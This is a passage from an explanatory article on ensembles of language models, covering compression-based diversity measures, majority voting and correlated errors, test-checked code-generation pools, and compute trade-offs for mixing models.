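Adding up the joint failure rates of the three pairs counts a question once if two models fail on it and three times if all three do, so subtracting 2*F* leaves the share on which the vote fails. In the first row of the earlier example, *D* is 5% and *F* is 0.9%, so the gain is −3.2 points. Any measure built from the same joint failures will be related to *G*. But when Kim tried to predict the gain on new questions, none of the five diversity measures materially improved the prediction once every member's accuracy was known.

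A measure that doesn't use test results at all avoids this circularity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. If *C*(*x*) is the length of text *x* after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

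(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Texts that share phrases and structure compress better together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each text and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts. That part reflects only text length and character frequency.

On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure picked the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once this distance was held fixed.

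Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five models for a majority vote. Per 100 questions, the chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for groups of equal accuracy. The remaining questions had no majority answer. Diversity can therefore help in choosing among equally accurate groups, but this comparison doesn't show whether a group does better than the single best model. The drop in wrong answers, about a tenth, is also small compared with the differences in accuracy between models, so a designer would do better to measure accuracy first and use diversity to choose among models that are about equally good.

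### When tests can check the answers

Weak models can't outvote a strong one if a checker chooses the answer. For programs, the checker is usually a set of tests. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) gave programming and bug-fixing tasks to ten models from five families, each with about 7 to 16 billion parameters. In the most favourable case, the models together solved 83% more problems than the best one alone.

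Running the tests on every program can take a lot of computation, so the team also looked for ways to pick a few programs from each pool. Choosing programs that resembled many others led to what the team calls a "popularity trap", because models often wrote similar wrong programs. Choosing dissimilar programs captured up to 95% of the pool's potential, and it worked even with just two models. Near-copies of a program would count as support in a vote, but they waste tests when a checker makes the final decision.

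The 83% is an upper limit for small models that are now old. Chen tested 18 models from 2026, including some of the strongest, on 63 hard programming problems with automatic tests. The best model solved 52. Together the models solved 58, about 12% more, and all 18 failed on the other five.

Both comparisons also favour the pool by giving it more attempts than the single model. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) raised the share of real software issues that one model solved from 15.9% to 56% by allowing it up to 250 attempts at each issue. A fair test of a pool of 18 models would give the best single model 18 attempts.

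*Understanding Inference Scaling Laws for Mixtures of LLMs* finds that, with the same total compute, a mixture of weak models that need little compute and strong models that need more can beat the best single-model strategy by over 5%. It also proves that repeating one model is still the most efficient choice for any single problem.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two kinds of problem are equally common, and two models have the same price. Each model solves one kind on 30% of attempts and never solves the other. With ten attempts and a perfect checker, either model alone solves 97% of its own kind and none of the other, or 49% overall. Five attempts by each model solve 83% of each kind. If the system could distinguish the two kinds, it could give all ten attempts to the right model and solve 97%. Mixing models is therefore useful when the right one can't be identified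 in advance, and it gains less as the models' strengths become more alike.
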